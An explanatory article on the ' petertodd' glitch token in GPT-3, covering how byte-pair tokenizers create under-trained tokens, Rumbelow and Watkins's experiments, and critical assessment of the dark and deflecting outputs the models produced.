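# The ' petertodd' glitch token and the stories told about it

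## How a Bitcoin developer's username became a glitch token, January and February 2023

The string ' petertodd', with a space in front, is one of the 50,257 tokens, or units of text, that GPT-3, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2020, reads and writes. In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, two researchers at the London office of SERI-MATS, a training programme in AI safety, found that GPT-3 could not reliably repeat ' petertodd' or about a hundred other tokens. People soon called these glitch tokens. Most of them drew nonsense or evasion from the model. ' petertodd' also drew hostile and apocalyptic text, and over the next three years people turned it into a horror story, a mythology and an example in arguments about AI. The token almost certainly comes from the username of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, but nothing the models wrote is evidence about him.

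### How a string gets into the list

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. The model receives only each token's number, not its letters. Engineers draw up the list before they train the model, usually with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes this procedure as a greedy algorithm that runs on a smaller sample of text than the model is trained on.

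GPT-3 uses the token list built for GPT-2, a 2019 model. The list started with the 256 possible bytes, which are enough to write any text. A program then counted every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, joined the most common pair into a new token, and repeated the process with the new token included. Early merges produced fragments such as 'th', and later ones produced whole words. After 50,000 merges and the addition of a special marker for the end of a document, the list was fixed at 50,257 tokens.

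Tokens are numbered in order of creation, so a lower number roughly indicates a more common string. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) lists ' petertodd' as number 37444, which puts it at about the 37,200th merge. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins) lists ' phosphate' as number 46926 and ' Kardashian' as number 48099. Peter Todd's username therefore appeared at least as often as the word 'Kardashian' in whatever text OpenAI fed to the tokenizer. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* also lists 'ertodd', evidently the piece that joined ' pet' to form ' petertodd'. Byte-pair encoding keeps its intermediate pieces, so 'ertodd' remains a separate token even though the longer token now absorbs nearly every 'ertodd' in running text.

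A token's place in the list carries no information about what the string means. For each token, the model holds an embedding, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary as GPT-2) that can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. The numbers start out more or less random, and training adjusts them as the token comes up. A token that rarely comes up stays under-trained. In models such as GPT-J, which keep separate embeddings for input and output, Land and Bartolo expect the input embedding of such a token to stay near its small starting value or shrink towards zero. In GPT-2, which uses one set of embeddings for both, the unused tokens all drift in a common direction because every training step makes them a little less likely as output.

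What matters, then, is whether the text that shaped the list resembles the text that trained the model. Land and Bartolo tested this on some two dozen models. They took the most suspicious 2 per cent of each model's tokens, wrote repetitive prompts after which an ordinary token would be very likely to come next, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it even a 1 per cent chance. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, had 67 confirmed tokens out of 999 candidates. GPT-J, whose makers took over GPT-2's list but trained on other text, had 200. Those 200 include ' SolidGoldMagikarp', the most famous of the glitch tokens, which did not show up among the confirmed tokens of GPT-2. A second pair of models gives much the same picture:

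| Model | Where its list came from | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J | borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | made from the model's own training text | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo | borrowed from GPT-NeoX, with additions | 178 of 993 |

These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but using a borrowed token list seems to make glitch tokens more likely. OLMo's training text is public, so Land and Bartolo could check their measures against actual token counts. The measures closely matched the counts, from tokens that never occur to the most common ones.

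GPT-3 also uses GPT-2's token list. Nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-3's embeddings or a count of ' petertodd' in its training text, so the claim that the token was under-trained is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

### Odd strings near the centre

Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens by accident while sorting the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters and listing the tokens nearest the middle of each cluster. Most of the clusters made sense, but the same peculiar strings kept turning up in the lists. Rumbelow and Watkins worked out that these tokens were close to the centre of the whole cloud of embeddings, which put them near every cluster. In GPT-J, the average token lies at a distance of 1.00 from the centre, and ' SolidGoldMagikarp' lies at 0.06.

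The odd tokens tended to lie close to the centre in the smallest GPT-2 as well as in GPT-J, but in GPT-2 XL they tended to be as far from it as possible. Rumbelow and Watkins had no firm explanation for this. They found the tokens by looking near the centre, but closeness to the centre does not define a glitch token.

When Watkins asked ChatGPT about the strings, it responded that ' SolidGoldMagikarp' was the word "distribute". A few people on Twitter also knew about this. In a thread from 2 February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one user reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, a late GPT-3 model, very reliably output "distribute", while text-davinci-002 output "disperse". This user had been using such answers to work out which models OpenAI had built from which.

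The stranger results came from davinci-instruct-beta, an early GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Rumbelow and Watkins asked it to repeat each token, using twelve wordings of one polite request. Sometimes the model answered with another glitch token. Asked for ' Dragonbound', it answered "Deity". It also gave evasive replies such as "You are not authorized to access this information". About 15 per cent of the completions (the model's replies) contained ' newcom', an ordinary token that was not in the requests. To 'StreamerBot' it replied "You're a jerk", and to a string of question marks and hyphens it always replied with a ruder version of that insult. Rumbelow and Watkins ended up with 374 suspected glitch tokens and judged 133 of them "truly weird", by a definition they admitted was fuzzy.

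All of this happened at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of the next token is. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer, but with glitch tokens it often did not. Near-ties would explain this, because when two tokens are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences between runs can change which one the model picks.

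A test by Rumbelow and Watkins suggests that models have more trouble with glitch tokens than with other odd-looking strings. They showed three smaller models a few examples of a string followed by its copy, and then a new string to copy. GPT-J copied all 100 random English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. A nonsense string is split into several familiar pieces, which the model can copy one after another, whereas a glitch token is a single, largely unfamiliar piece.

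### "Immediately!"

' petertodd' was at first an unremarkable item on the list. Requests to repeat it had produced some memorable gibberish, which the model spelled out letter by letter without being told to. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (Watkins, 2024) gives the fullest account of what came next. Watkins had noticed that trivial changes to a prompt, even replacing double quotation marks with single ones, could lead to completely different outputs. All his prompts so far had been courteous, so one Tuesday afternoon in mid-January he tried a brusquer one, which kept the word "Please" but asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat the string "immediately!" The next token on his list was ' petertodd', and the model responded with "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!", written in capitals with hyphens between the letters.

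Watkins called Rumbelow over, and colleagues gathered round the screen. Somebody wondered if it was a prank or a hidden joke by OpenAI's programmers. The sentence sounded like a quotation, but a Google search found no source for it.

Retellings tend to leave out that the same prompt at the same setting produced two outputs "in roughly equal measure". The second was an N followed by a long run of lowercase n's. Both outputs begin with N and a hyphen and differ at the next letter, as one would expect if 'O' and 'n' were about equally likely there. The sentence was also one of many thousands of completions that Rumbelow and Watkins generated, across more than a hundred tokens and about a dozen wordings, and the word "immediately!" did nothing noteworthy for any other glitch token. The output was real and reproducible, but they found it in a very wide search, and anyone who searches that widely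 will find something striking.

When Watkins ran the prompt again in late 2023, the output was different. The spelled-out text now began "NOTHING IS FAIRE NOW THAT IS" and then looped, though the run of n's was still there. He concluded that the model's parameters had changed slightly, since he could still reach the old sentence by mostly taking the most likely token and occasionally another from the top five. He could not say why OpenAI would have changed a model it was about to retire.

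### Where the strings came from

Rumbelow and Watkins published their findings in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, which LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* index dates to 5 February 2023. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a major topic, eagerly took up the question of where the tokens came from. Nine days later, Rumbelow and Watkins were able to publish a catalogue, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023).

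Several of the tokens are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post the whole numbers in order. They include SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Adinida and davidjl123, whose name appears in the token list without its digits, as ' davidjl'. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reports that davidjl123 made 163,477 posts, and a username repeated that often can appear more frequently than many English words.

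Another family of tokens comes from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. It includes ' Skydragon', ' Mechdragon' and ' Leilan', the name of a fire goddess in the game. Watkins reports that a reader who writes as nostalgebraist found garbled logs connected with the game in the publicly accessible fifth of the text used to build the token list. Three more tokens seem to come from a dungeon in the game that the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins sponsored for a while in Japan. The rest of the catalogue includes fragments from the games Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program and from the page code of online shops. Nearly all of the catalogue is text that machines generated or that people produced in a machine-like way.

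Lao Mein (2024) points out in *A new class of glitch tokens* that a fragment that rarely occurs outside its parent string gets its number in the token list at almost the same time as the parent. For example, ' TheNitrome' is 42089 and ' TheNitromeFan' is 42090. Their neighbours include three-digit numbers such as '412', which fits an origin in a Reddit forum devoted to counting. Lao Mein also searched a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text and traced almost every string in the catalogue. This makes it hard to believe an early theory that somebody had removed most of these strings before GPT-2's training began.

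' petertodd' and ' gmaxwell' fit none of these groups. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* attributes the first to the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, and the evidence is strong for an attribution of this kind. Todd uses 'petertodd' on Reddit and on the code-sharing site GitHub, he owns petertodd.org, and the models' completions about the token often mention Bitcoin. ' gmaxwell' is the GitHub handle of Gregory Maxwell, another Bitcoin developer and a friend of Todd's. Knowing whose handles these are doesn't explain how they became common enough to enter the list, and then too rare for the model to learn.

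Maxwell offered what he called a wild guess in the comments under the first post. Both men had been targets of much paid harassment on Reddit. Perhaps those posts were in the text when OpenAI built the tokenizer, and somebody later filtered them out because the model had started to defame the two men. The essayist Gwern Branwen thought this very unlikely, because OpenAI's early models were rough prototypes whose builders did little data cleaning, let alone on behalf of two individuals, and because ChatGPT could give a decent short biography of each man. Maxwell answered that a filter for repetitive spam, or Reddit's own deletions, would have had the same effect on the tokens without anybody targeting posts about the two men. Branwen found that more plausible but still short of evidence. It requires OpenAI to have built the tokenizer on an earlier version of the training text, and the GPT-2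 paper mentions no such version.

The biographies are weaker evidence than Branwen suggested, because a question about "Peter Todd", in two words with capitals, reaches the model as different tokens and so doesn't test ' petertodd'. The borrowed list also makes a deletion unnecessary, because a handle could be common in GPT-2's text and rare in GPT-3's without anyone removing anything. The embeddings slightly support this explanation. In the same exchange with Maxwell, Watkins noted that ' petertodd' is the 74th-closest token to the centre in GPT-J but lies at an average distance in both GPT-2 models. None of this explains why the list includes two Bitcoin developers who know each other and hardly any other recognisable person. Branwen agreed with Maxwell that the two handles probably share a cause, but nobody has found one.

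### ChatGPT stops glitching

Around 14 February 2023, with interest near its peak, ChatGPT was suddenly able to repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. Requests for a poem about ' petertodd', which had often produced poems about ChatGPT itself, now produced cheerful rhymes praising Peter Todd and Bitcoin.

The timing suggested that OpenAI had read the posts and reacted. In April 2023 Watkins still wrote of a "patch". He also wrote that the string probably no longer entered the model as token 37444, but as ' pet', 'erto' and 'dd', three well-trained tokens from which ChatGPT could make out a name. By January 2024 he doubted that there had been a patch. OpenAI had at some point moved ChatGPT from the old list of 50,257 tokens to a new one of about 100,000, known as cl100k_base. If the switch happened on or about 14 February, it would have had these effects even if OpenAI had not considered glitch tokens.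 Watkins inferred this from the model's behaviour, but it is the simpler explanation, and it explains the change for all the old glitch tokens that are missing from the new list.

A new list can have bad entries of its own. In June 2023 GPT-4 was still misreading ' davidjl' as "jndl" or "JDL", as Willison noted. Willison (2025) describes similar trouble in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of which misread the token ' Nameeee' as an emoji. The GPT-3 models kept the old list. Anyone with access to OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out prompts, could keep sending them ' petertodd' until the company shut them down on 4 January 2024.

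## What GPT-3 wrote about ' petertodd' and ' Leilan', February 2023 to January 2024

After ChatGPT stopped glitching, Watkins continued in the Playground with three GPT-3 models. davinci is the base model, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text. davinci-instruct-beta, the source of the "madness" sentence, follows instructions imperfectly. text-davinci-003 follows them well, and its answers are much more polite. His main report, *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, came out on 15 April 2023. For most prompts he collected about 250 completions at temperature 0.7, where answers vary from run to run, and added some at temperature 0. The three models' answers about ' petertodd' differed so often that it makes little sense to say what "GPT-3" wrote without naming the model.

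### Poems and folktales

When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta "So what's the deal with" the token, many answers read as if he had asked about a different word, most often "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" or "neoliberalism". When he asked more formally what the model could tell him about the string, the words were instead "nanometre", "neutrino", "nebulous" and "nationalism", which have little in common except that they start with N. So the hostile theme depended on how the question was worded, even within one model.

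It came through more strongly in poetry. davinci-instruct-beta answered plain requests for a poem about ' petertodd' with verses on nuclear war, parasites, rotting flesh and the end of the world. One begins "Nihilist, nihilist / You're like a rash on my brain". Another includes "I don't know what / this is, / but I'm sure / it's bad." Watkins picked these examples, but he also put 400 of the poems online unedited for anyone who doubted the tendency. He mentions a much smaller number of warm poems, some about cryptocurrency, and some with no mood, including one that notes the use of fentanyl derivatives as painkillers. He didn't count the poems of each kind, so the proportion is his impression from reading many of them.

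The base model, davinci, rarely wrote a poem when asked. Watkins got slightly better results by putting the request inside a made-up conversation with a helpful assistant and writing the start of the assistant's reply himself. The model then usually named a subject and went off topic. The subject was most often "him", but others included "the entity you asked for", "king of ethereum" and "Lord Noodle".

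davinci was better at stories. Watkins asked it for the story of ' petertodd' and the duck, then worked through other animals. In these tales a wolf celebrates having driven a sheep to suicide, a dead swan turns the water black, and God gets stuck in a loop, punishing a horse over and over. A secret service agent bullies an octopus into assassinating a president. There is also a drug-dealing rabbit. The folktale wording can't be the whole reason for this, because the same prompt with ' Leilan' in it tended to produce something much sweeter. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins describes the typical ' Leilan' version, in which a little girl finds a wounded duck and nurses it back to health. With ' petertodd', the Devil turned up, or somebody tortured the duck for all eternity, or at the very least a fight broke out. He gives examples of both kinds but no counts.

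He reports that davinci-instruct-beta continued "This is the tale of petertodd and" with a quest to rule or destroy the world, or the universe, in almost 20 per cent of 250 cases. The davinci model often produced similar stories, but at temperature 0 it wrote one in which ' petertodd' saved the world.

Some of the more dramatic completions are weaker evidence, because their prompts had already supplied the character. Watkins staged an interview with "the deity ' petertodd'" and asked about its policy towards humanity. davinci produced a bureaucratic god that described itself as an "absorptive capacity maximizer". For another interview, he told davinci that an arrogant "linguistic entity" had surfaced inside a language model, and he gave it lines saved from earlier completions. He admitted that the resulting plans for world domination were "not that surprising".

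Entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, also came up repeatedly. Watkins concluded that davinci and davinci-instruct-beta strongly associate it with the token, and suggested that a model trained on human stories might portray entropy as humanity's ultimate opponent. The theme recurs across quite different prompts, but the evidence for the association is again a list of examples.

### Satan, Sauron and Ned Flanders

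The character tests are easier to assess because Watkins counted the answers. He asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from the Bible was most closely related to ' petertodd', told it to give just one name, and ran the prompt 250 times at temperature 0.7. He then replaced the Bible in the prompt with other sources.

| Source | Most common answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan, 75 | Judas Iscariot, 22 |
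| *The Lord of the Rings* | Sauron, 78 | Gollum, 71 |
| *Harry Potter* | Voldemort, 89 | Albus Dumbledore, 25 |
| *Doctor Who* | The Master, 151 | The Doctor, 55 |
| *Star Wars* | Darth Sidious, 93 | Jar Jar Binks, 40 |
| *Star Trek* | Q, 131 | The Borg, 11 |
| Shakespeare | Iago, 78 | Macbeth, 20 |
| Comic books | Ultron, 53 | Galactus, 18 |
| *The Simpsons* | Mr Burns, 47 | Ned Flanders and Nelson Muntz, 28 each |
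| Greek mythology | Prometheus, 60 | Hades, 13 |
| Hindu deities | Shiva, 58 | Vishnu, 48 |
| Tarot cards | The Tower, 142 | The Devil, 35 |

In most rows the most common answer is the chief villain. In the Tarot row it is the card of sudden, violent upheaval. The Bible row understates the pattern, because "The Devil", "Lucifer" and "The Antichrist" account for another 37 answers. Watkins thought the Master did especially well because *Doctor Who* has one clear hero and one clear enemy.

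Other rows fit less well. Prometheus stole fire for humanity and is hardly a villain. Shiva is a destroyer, but Vishnu, the preserver, was close behind with 48, and Brahma, the creator, had 41, so the model may have just been listing the best-known gods. Ned Flanders, the Simpsons' kind and devout neighbour, tied with the school bully. The comic-book counts add up to 273 rather than 250, so at least one is wrong.

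The bigger problem is that Watkins's post gives no control counts for these questions, meaning counts from the same prompts with a different name in them. Perhaps davinci-instruct-beta would have named Satan fairly often for any odd username. That seems unlikely to account for 151 answers naming the Master, but without a control nobody can say how much of the pattern is specific to ' petertodd'.

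text-davinci-003 provides a comparison of another sort, because it got similar questions and mostly didn't choose villains. Its favourite from the Bible was Melchizedek, a mysterious priest-king. It chose the fussy robot C-3PO from *Star Wars*, the android Data from *Star Trek*, Comic Book Guy from *The Simpsons*, Prospero from Shakespeare and the Hermit from the Tarot. In the world of *Harry Potter* it preferred Snape. GPT-4, when Watkins showed it this list, suggested that the characters were all knowledgeable and rather solitary. So the questions themselves don't force a villain out of every model.

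The models differed most when Watkins prompted each one, at temperature 0, to name the archetype that ' petertodd' represented. The outputs of davinci and davinci-instruct-beta described an anti-hero, while those of text-davinci-003 described a hero. Watkins attributed this to the later model's training on human feedback, which rewards friendly and inoffensive answers. That is plausible, but he compared only finished models, so he could not isolate the effect of that training.

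### Ultron and the steering of civilisation

Ultron, who topped the comic-book list, is a robot supervillain from Marvel Comics. He also appeared in text-davinci-003's haiku about ' petertodd', one of which reads "Robots rule the world / The future is uncertain / But Ultron will prevail". Watkins had wondered if ChatGPT wrote poems about itself because it read the token as a blank, but requests with a blank or with various made-up strings didn't produce poems about ChatGPT.

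He then used text-davinci-003 to test the connection with AI, this time with two controls. These were "petertogg", a made-up name that looks similar, and ' gmaxwell', the glitch token from Gregory Maxwell's username. When Watkins asked what you would get if you allowed ' petertodd' to steer human civilisation, almost 60 per cent of the completions mentioned AI or computer algorithms, and almost 25 per cent mentioned Ultron. With either control, about 4 per cent mentioned AI and none mentioned Ultron.

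Two less leading questions gave smaller differences in the same direction. Watkins asked what you get when you cross ' petertodd' with language, and about 35 per cent of the completions mentioned AI, compared with 4 per cent for "petertogg" and 6 per cent for ' gmaxwell'. He also asked for something reassuring about ' petertodd', and around 15 per cent of the answers described a powerful AI system, usually called Proteus after the shape-shifting Greek god, compared with none for either control.

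These are the best-controlled results in the April post. The "petertogg" figures rule out the wording of the questions as the main cause. The ' gmaxwell' figures make it hard to attribute the effect to Bitcoin or to glitch tokens in general, although one other glitch token is a small sample. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* reports that ChatGPT's poems about the Puzzle & Dragons token ' Mechdragon' also took "I" or AI as their subject. And when Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what kind of technology it associated with ' Leilan', 62 per cent of 250 completions mentioned AI. AI is a likely answer to a question about technology, and he reports no control for it, but davinci-instruct-beta mentioned AI or robotics in only 3.2 per cent of its answers to the same question. The link with AI was therefore real in text-davinci-003, but ' petertodd' may not have been the only token to have it.

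Watkins thought the model connected ' petertodd' with powerful AI systems "such as itself". The counts support the connection with AI, but they don't show whether the model was in any sense referring to itself.

### Poems about somebody else

text-davinci-003 usually wouldn't write about ' petertodd' at all. Watkins would ask for a poem about it, and the model would cheerfully announce a poem about ' Leilan', ' Skydragon' or ' Pyrrha' and supply some competent verses about courage, wisdom or beauty. He later called this deflection, meaning that the model replaces the name in the request with another. It was not how the model treated unfamiliar names in general. If he made up a name, text-davinci-003 dutifully praised its bearer, typically for courage if the name sounded male and for beauty if it sounded female.

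Watkins ran one such request 2,000 times at temperature 0.7. ' Leilan' appeared in 1,042 of the poems, ' Pyrrha' in 488, ' Skydragon' in 485 and ' Tsukuyomi', the name of a Japanese moon god, in 168. Only 12 poems mentioned ' petertodd'. (The post gives this as 6 per cent, but 12 in 2,000 is 0.6 per cent.) The counts overlap, because a poem could name ' Skydragon' as its subject and then be about ' Leilan'. They are also specific to this prompt, and putting quotation marks around ' petertodd' changed the results significantly.

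Three of the four names come from Puzzle & Dragons. Watkins first thought that ' Pyrrha' did too, but later traced it to Pyrrha Nikos, a warrior in the web series *RWBY*. Many other glitch tokens also led to one another, and with the right prompt ' petertodd' seemed to lead to almost any of them. For months Watkins found none that led back to ' petertodd'. The first exception came in late July 2023, when a prompt about ' gmaxwell' and another glitch token produced an unsurprising story in which ' gmaxwell' and ' petertodd' worked together on Bitcoin.

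As the shutdown of 4 January 2024 approached, Watkins wanted better data on deflection. He wrote 96 versions of the request, from "Please write a heartwarming * about petertodd" to threats and appeals for help with world domination. He replaced the asterisk with each of 48 kinds of text, including psalms, dad jokes, obituaries and customer complaints, which made 4,608 prompts. Each prompt ended with the start of the assistant's reply ("Sure, here is a psalm about"), so the next token would normally begin the subject's name. He recorded the five most likely next tokens for each prompt and did not generate the texts themselves.

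' Skydragon' had the highest average score, 0.2215, followed by ' Leilan' with 0.2168 and ' Pyrrha' with 0.1096. ' Tsukuyomi', ' petertodd', ' sqor' (from Kerbal Space Program) and ' Ultron' came next.

Watkins calls the scores "quasi-probabilities". A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every token in its list. A token's true probability is *e* raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all 50,257 tokens. OpenAI's interface gave Watkins only the top five tokens, so he divided by the sum for those five, which makes every score too high. For example, if the top five tokens share 40 per cent of the real probability, a token with a real probability of 10 per cent gets a score of 0.25. The inflation is greatest where the model spread its probability most widely across tokens. When Watkins checked a couple of the prompts by running them many times,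 the real frequencies were about half his scores.

The scores show that ' Skydragon' and ' Leilan' were far ahead of the rest, but they aren't reliable enough to rank one above the other. The averages also depend on which requests Watkins happened to write. ' Leilan' was more than twice as common as ' Skydragon' in the 2,000 poems, but Watkins counted every name anywhere in those poems, while these scores cover only the first token of the announced subject. ' Leilan' did have higher top scores, with its 100 highest ranging from 0.687 to 0.902, compared with 0.504 to 0.615 for ' Skydragon'.

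The name that the models substituted for ' petertodd' depended on the request. A request for a beautiful psalm about ' petertodd' typically produced one about ' Leilan', a request for a futuristic blurb produced one about ' Skydragon', and a request for a warning to further evil plans for world domination produced one about ' Ultron'. A program that predicts the next word would be expected to do roughly this, since "psalm" makes a goddess more likely and "evil plans" a supervillain. But this doesn't explain why a model playing a helpful assistant would drop the requested name at all, and Watkins still had no explanation when the models went offline.

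### A fire goddess turns to the moon

In Puzzle & Dragons, Leilan is a winged woman with flaming swords who is also a dragon. Watkins could find no mythological source for her, but a player commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp III* pointed out that Leilan and three of her siblings correspond to four Chinese constellations (a white tiger, a black tortoise, a blue dragon and, for Leilan, a red bird).

Little of this appeared in the models' poems. Both davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 portrayed ' Leilan' as a goddess of the moon, beauty and love. Watkins proposed that the models had mixed up the game character with Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria. People in the ancient city there probably worshipped Ishtar, also known as Inanna, for a long time, so the token might have appeared in training texts about Mesopotamian goddesses. At temperature 0, text-davinci-003 did call ' Leilan'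 the patron goddess of Uruk, but that goddess was Inanna, and Mesopotamian mythology has no goddess called Leilan.

Watkins compared the models by having each complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times at temperature 0.7. The table gives the percentage of completions that mentioned each theme.

| Theme | text-davinci-003 | davinci-instruct-beta | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 93 | 67 | 43 |
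| Motherhood | 66 | 58 | 32 |
| Fertility | 87 | 16 | 8 |
| Mesopotamia | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| War | 26 | 6 | 15 |
| Love | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| The moon | 8 | 10 | 3 |

All three models made ' Leilan' a goddess more often than anything else on the list, and in davinci-instruct-beta and davinci motherhood came second. Tell Leilan would explain text-davinci-003's references to Mesopotamia well, but davinci-instruct-beta hardly ever mentioned the region and often brought in the Egyptian goddess Isis instead. The site also doesn't explain the moon poems very well, since the Mesopotamians linked Ishtar with the planet Venus.

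A simpler explanation for much of the table might be that "Leilan" sounds like a woman's name and the word "archetype" encourages answers from mythology. Trying the same prompt with an invented feminine name would have tested this, but Watkins reports no such control. The character also wasn't always female. When text-davinci-003 turned "the tale of petertodd" into a tale of ' Leilan', it made the character a brave, noble man about a fifth of the time.

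Watkins also prompted the models with both tokens together. Given "This is the tale of Leilan and petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta often wrote about twin gods of light and dark, or of fire and ice, who had once lived in harmony and then fallen out. One version was set in the world of *My Little Pony*. They were also opponents in davinci's stories, but text-davinci-003 often made them allies, sometimes after renaming ' petertodd'. In different stories they were lovers, siblings or rivals, and in some they had a child, in one case a cyborg that wanted to protect the Earth.

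The opposition impressed Watkins, who came to see ' Leilan' as a kind of inverse of ' petertodd', and *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* later looked for the same pairing in smaller models. In one story with both characters, davinci had ' Leilan' explain why she and ' petertodd' didn't get on: "He makes my vines wilt." But a story with two named characters needs some relationship between them, and rivals, lovers and estranged siblings are among the most common pairs in fiction. The contrast between the separate duck stories is better evidence, because neither token could influence how the model wrote about the other.

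## Why the text was so dark: the explanations and how far they can be tested

Under-training explains why GPT-3 made errors with ' petertodd', but not why the errors were so hostile, since most other glitch tokens led to nothing worse than nonsense or evasion. Watkins made the same distinction in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, writing that theory might account for erratic behaviour but not for "this kind of erratic behaviour". Readers of the post offered several explanations, and he later added one of his own.

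### What the prompts supplied

Some of the menace came from the prompts. The most extreme text in the April post followed what Watkins called the "planet" prompt. By then he thought of the token as a "semantic black hole", so he gave davinci the opening "If ' petertodd' were an astronomical object, it would be a" and felt fairly sure of the answer, but the model wrote "planet". It then compared getting ' petertodd' to do something with trying to "left a hippo with tweezers", called ' petertodd' a self-modifying loop, and listed mundane kinds of help that ' petertodd' would not provide.

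The loop caught Watkins's attention, so he added the planet, the hippo and the loop to the prompt, ended it with the word "loop", and ran it again. Davinci then reliably produced what he described as "a kind of psychotic malevolence", in the voice of something brilliant and deluded that wanted to drive the reader mad.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because davinci only continues the text it is given, and the new prompt looked like the start of a list of boasts about a stubborn program that rewrites itself. Plenty of fiction describes programs like that. Watkins had also picked the most suggestive line from a mostly mundane completion, and repeatedly feeding the oddest line back in will produce odder text. The obvious check would have been to put "petertogg" into the same three lines. Some of the data files linked from the post contain controls with randomly selected tokens, but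 the post doesn't report one for this prompt.

Watkins also listed dozens of memorable lines from "other assorted completions", without giving the prompt for each. In three of them, ' petertodd' can't be reasoned with, can't be bargained with, "doesn't feel pity, or remorse, or fear", and will not stop until you are dead. This is Kyle Reese's speech about the killer robot in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, almost word for word, with the first two statements swapped. Other lines follow Chuck Norris jokes, an internet genre about the action star's impossible toughness. "Doesn't sleep, it waits" and the claim to know the last digit of pi are both well-known jokes with the name changed. When a reader pointed out the resemblance, another correctly objected that the completions were far more varied, and included debugging logs and passages in South Indian scripts. But people remember the frightening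 lines, and some of the most frightening were borrowed.

Having GPT-3 spell out the token seems to have contributed to the dark text too. Watkins built a tool called SpellGPT, which had GPT-3 spell out a token letter by letter and displayed the likeliest continuations as a tree. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* he gives one result for each of five glitch tokens. The one for ' petertodd' mentions "my demonopolysystem", and the others are also dark. The mundane string 'DeliveryDate' led to "Death is not a joke". 'soType' led to a warning that the reader was not safe and had to leave "my computer", and ' SolidGoldMagikarp' led to a complaint of loneliness. These are selected examples, but they suggest that GPT-3 drifted towards ominous text whenever it spelled out a glitch token at length. The sentence about a "world of madness" was also in this letter-by-letter format.

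The better evidence for a dark tone comes from comparisons. The stories about a duck turned out very differently with ' Leilan' in the prompt, and text-davinci-003 mentioned Ultron when given ' petertodd' but not when given either of the control names. An explanation of the tone has to account for at least these differences.

### A random place in the embedding space

The simplest explanation is that the tone was an accident. If training hardly adjusted the token's embedding, it stayed in a more or less arbitrary place, and the model treated it as a mixture of whatever concepts lay in that direction. One reader called this the null hypothesis and warned against extracting too much meaning from "these tarot cards". There were so many glitch tokens that a single gloomy one isn't remarkable. The fact that davinci and davinci-instruct-beta both produced dark text is only weak evidence against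 this explanation, because OpenAI made the second model from the first, and the second probably inherited the embedding with little change.

An experiment could test this. *nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens* proposes sampling random points in the embedding space, on the theory that they would produce the same sort of behaviour as glitch tokens. Watkins did something similar with GPT-J. He gave the model embeddings that belonged to no token and asked for a typical definition. Anywhere close to the centre, the answer was "a person who is not a member of a group". At about the distance of most real tokens, the definitions also mentioned power and authority. Farther out, they involved royalty, religious groups, discrimination and holes, and farther still, many small, round or yellowish-white things.

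So meaningless points with no history behind them can produce consistent themes, but those themes were not villains or the end of the world. Some readers suspected that asking for a definition had shaped the answers, and Watkins found that few other prompts gave usable results.

Later work on under-trained tokens has mostly tried to find them. Land and Bartolo, for example, did not examine the mood of what a model wrote in place of the token. The known errors in DeepSeek's models are fairly dull. According to Willison, one token could come back as a mathematical expression. One project did look for another ' petertodd'. Vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, part of a software package's documentation, describes asking two small Qwen models for biographies, secrets, poems and synonyms. The answers were "only word salad", with no persona and no change of emotional tone.

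Vauban suggests two reasons: the models were small, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their makers had tuned them to follow instructions. The second is doubtful, at least in that general form, because davinci-instruct-beta had also been tuned that way and still wrote the bleak poems. Size is more plausible, because a model has to be fairly capable to turn a vague signal into a coherent villain.

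The pure accident theory doesn't explain why completions about ' petertodd' often mentioned Bitcoin, a topic connected to the real username. GPT-3 had learned something about the token, and it may have learned a tone along with the topic.

### Antagonist minus protagonist

Another suggestion starts from the fact that embeddings allow a rough kind of arithmetic. In word2vec, an older system for representing words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" is itself a list of numbers, but it isn't the embedding of any word. A comment under the April post proposed that ' petertodd' might have an embedding of this kind, roughly:

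(antagonist − protagonist) + 0.2 × (technology − person) + 0.2 × (words beginning with *n*)

The commenter was probably Jan Kulveit, since the comment uses "we" for a prediction made in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023). The proposal would explain how a token that the model couldn't say could still give any text a villainous flavour, because the token's numbers would stand for a quality with no word attached. It would also explain the AI theme and all the words starting with N.

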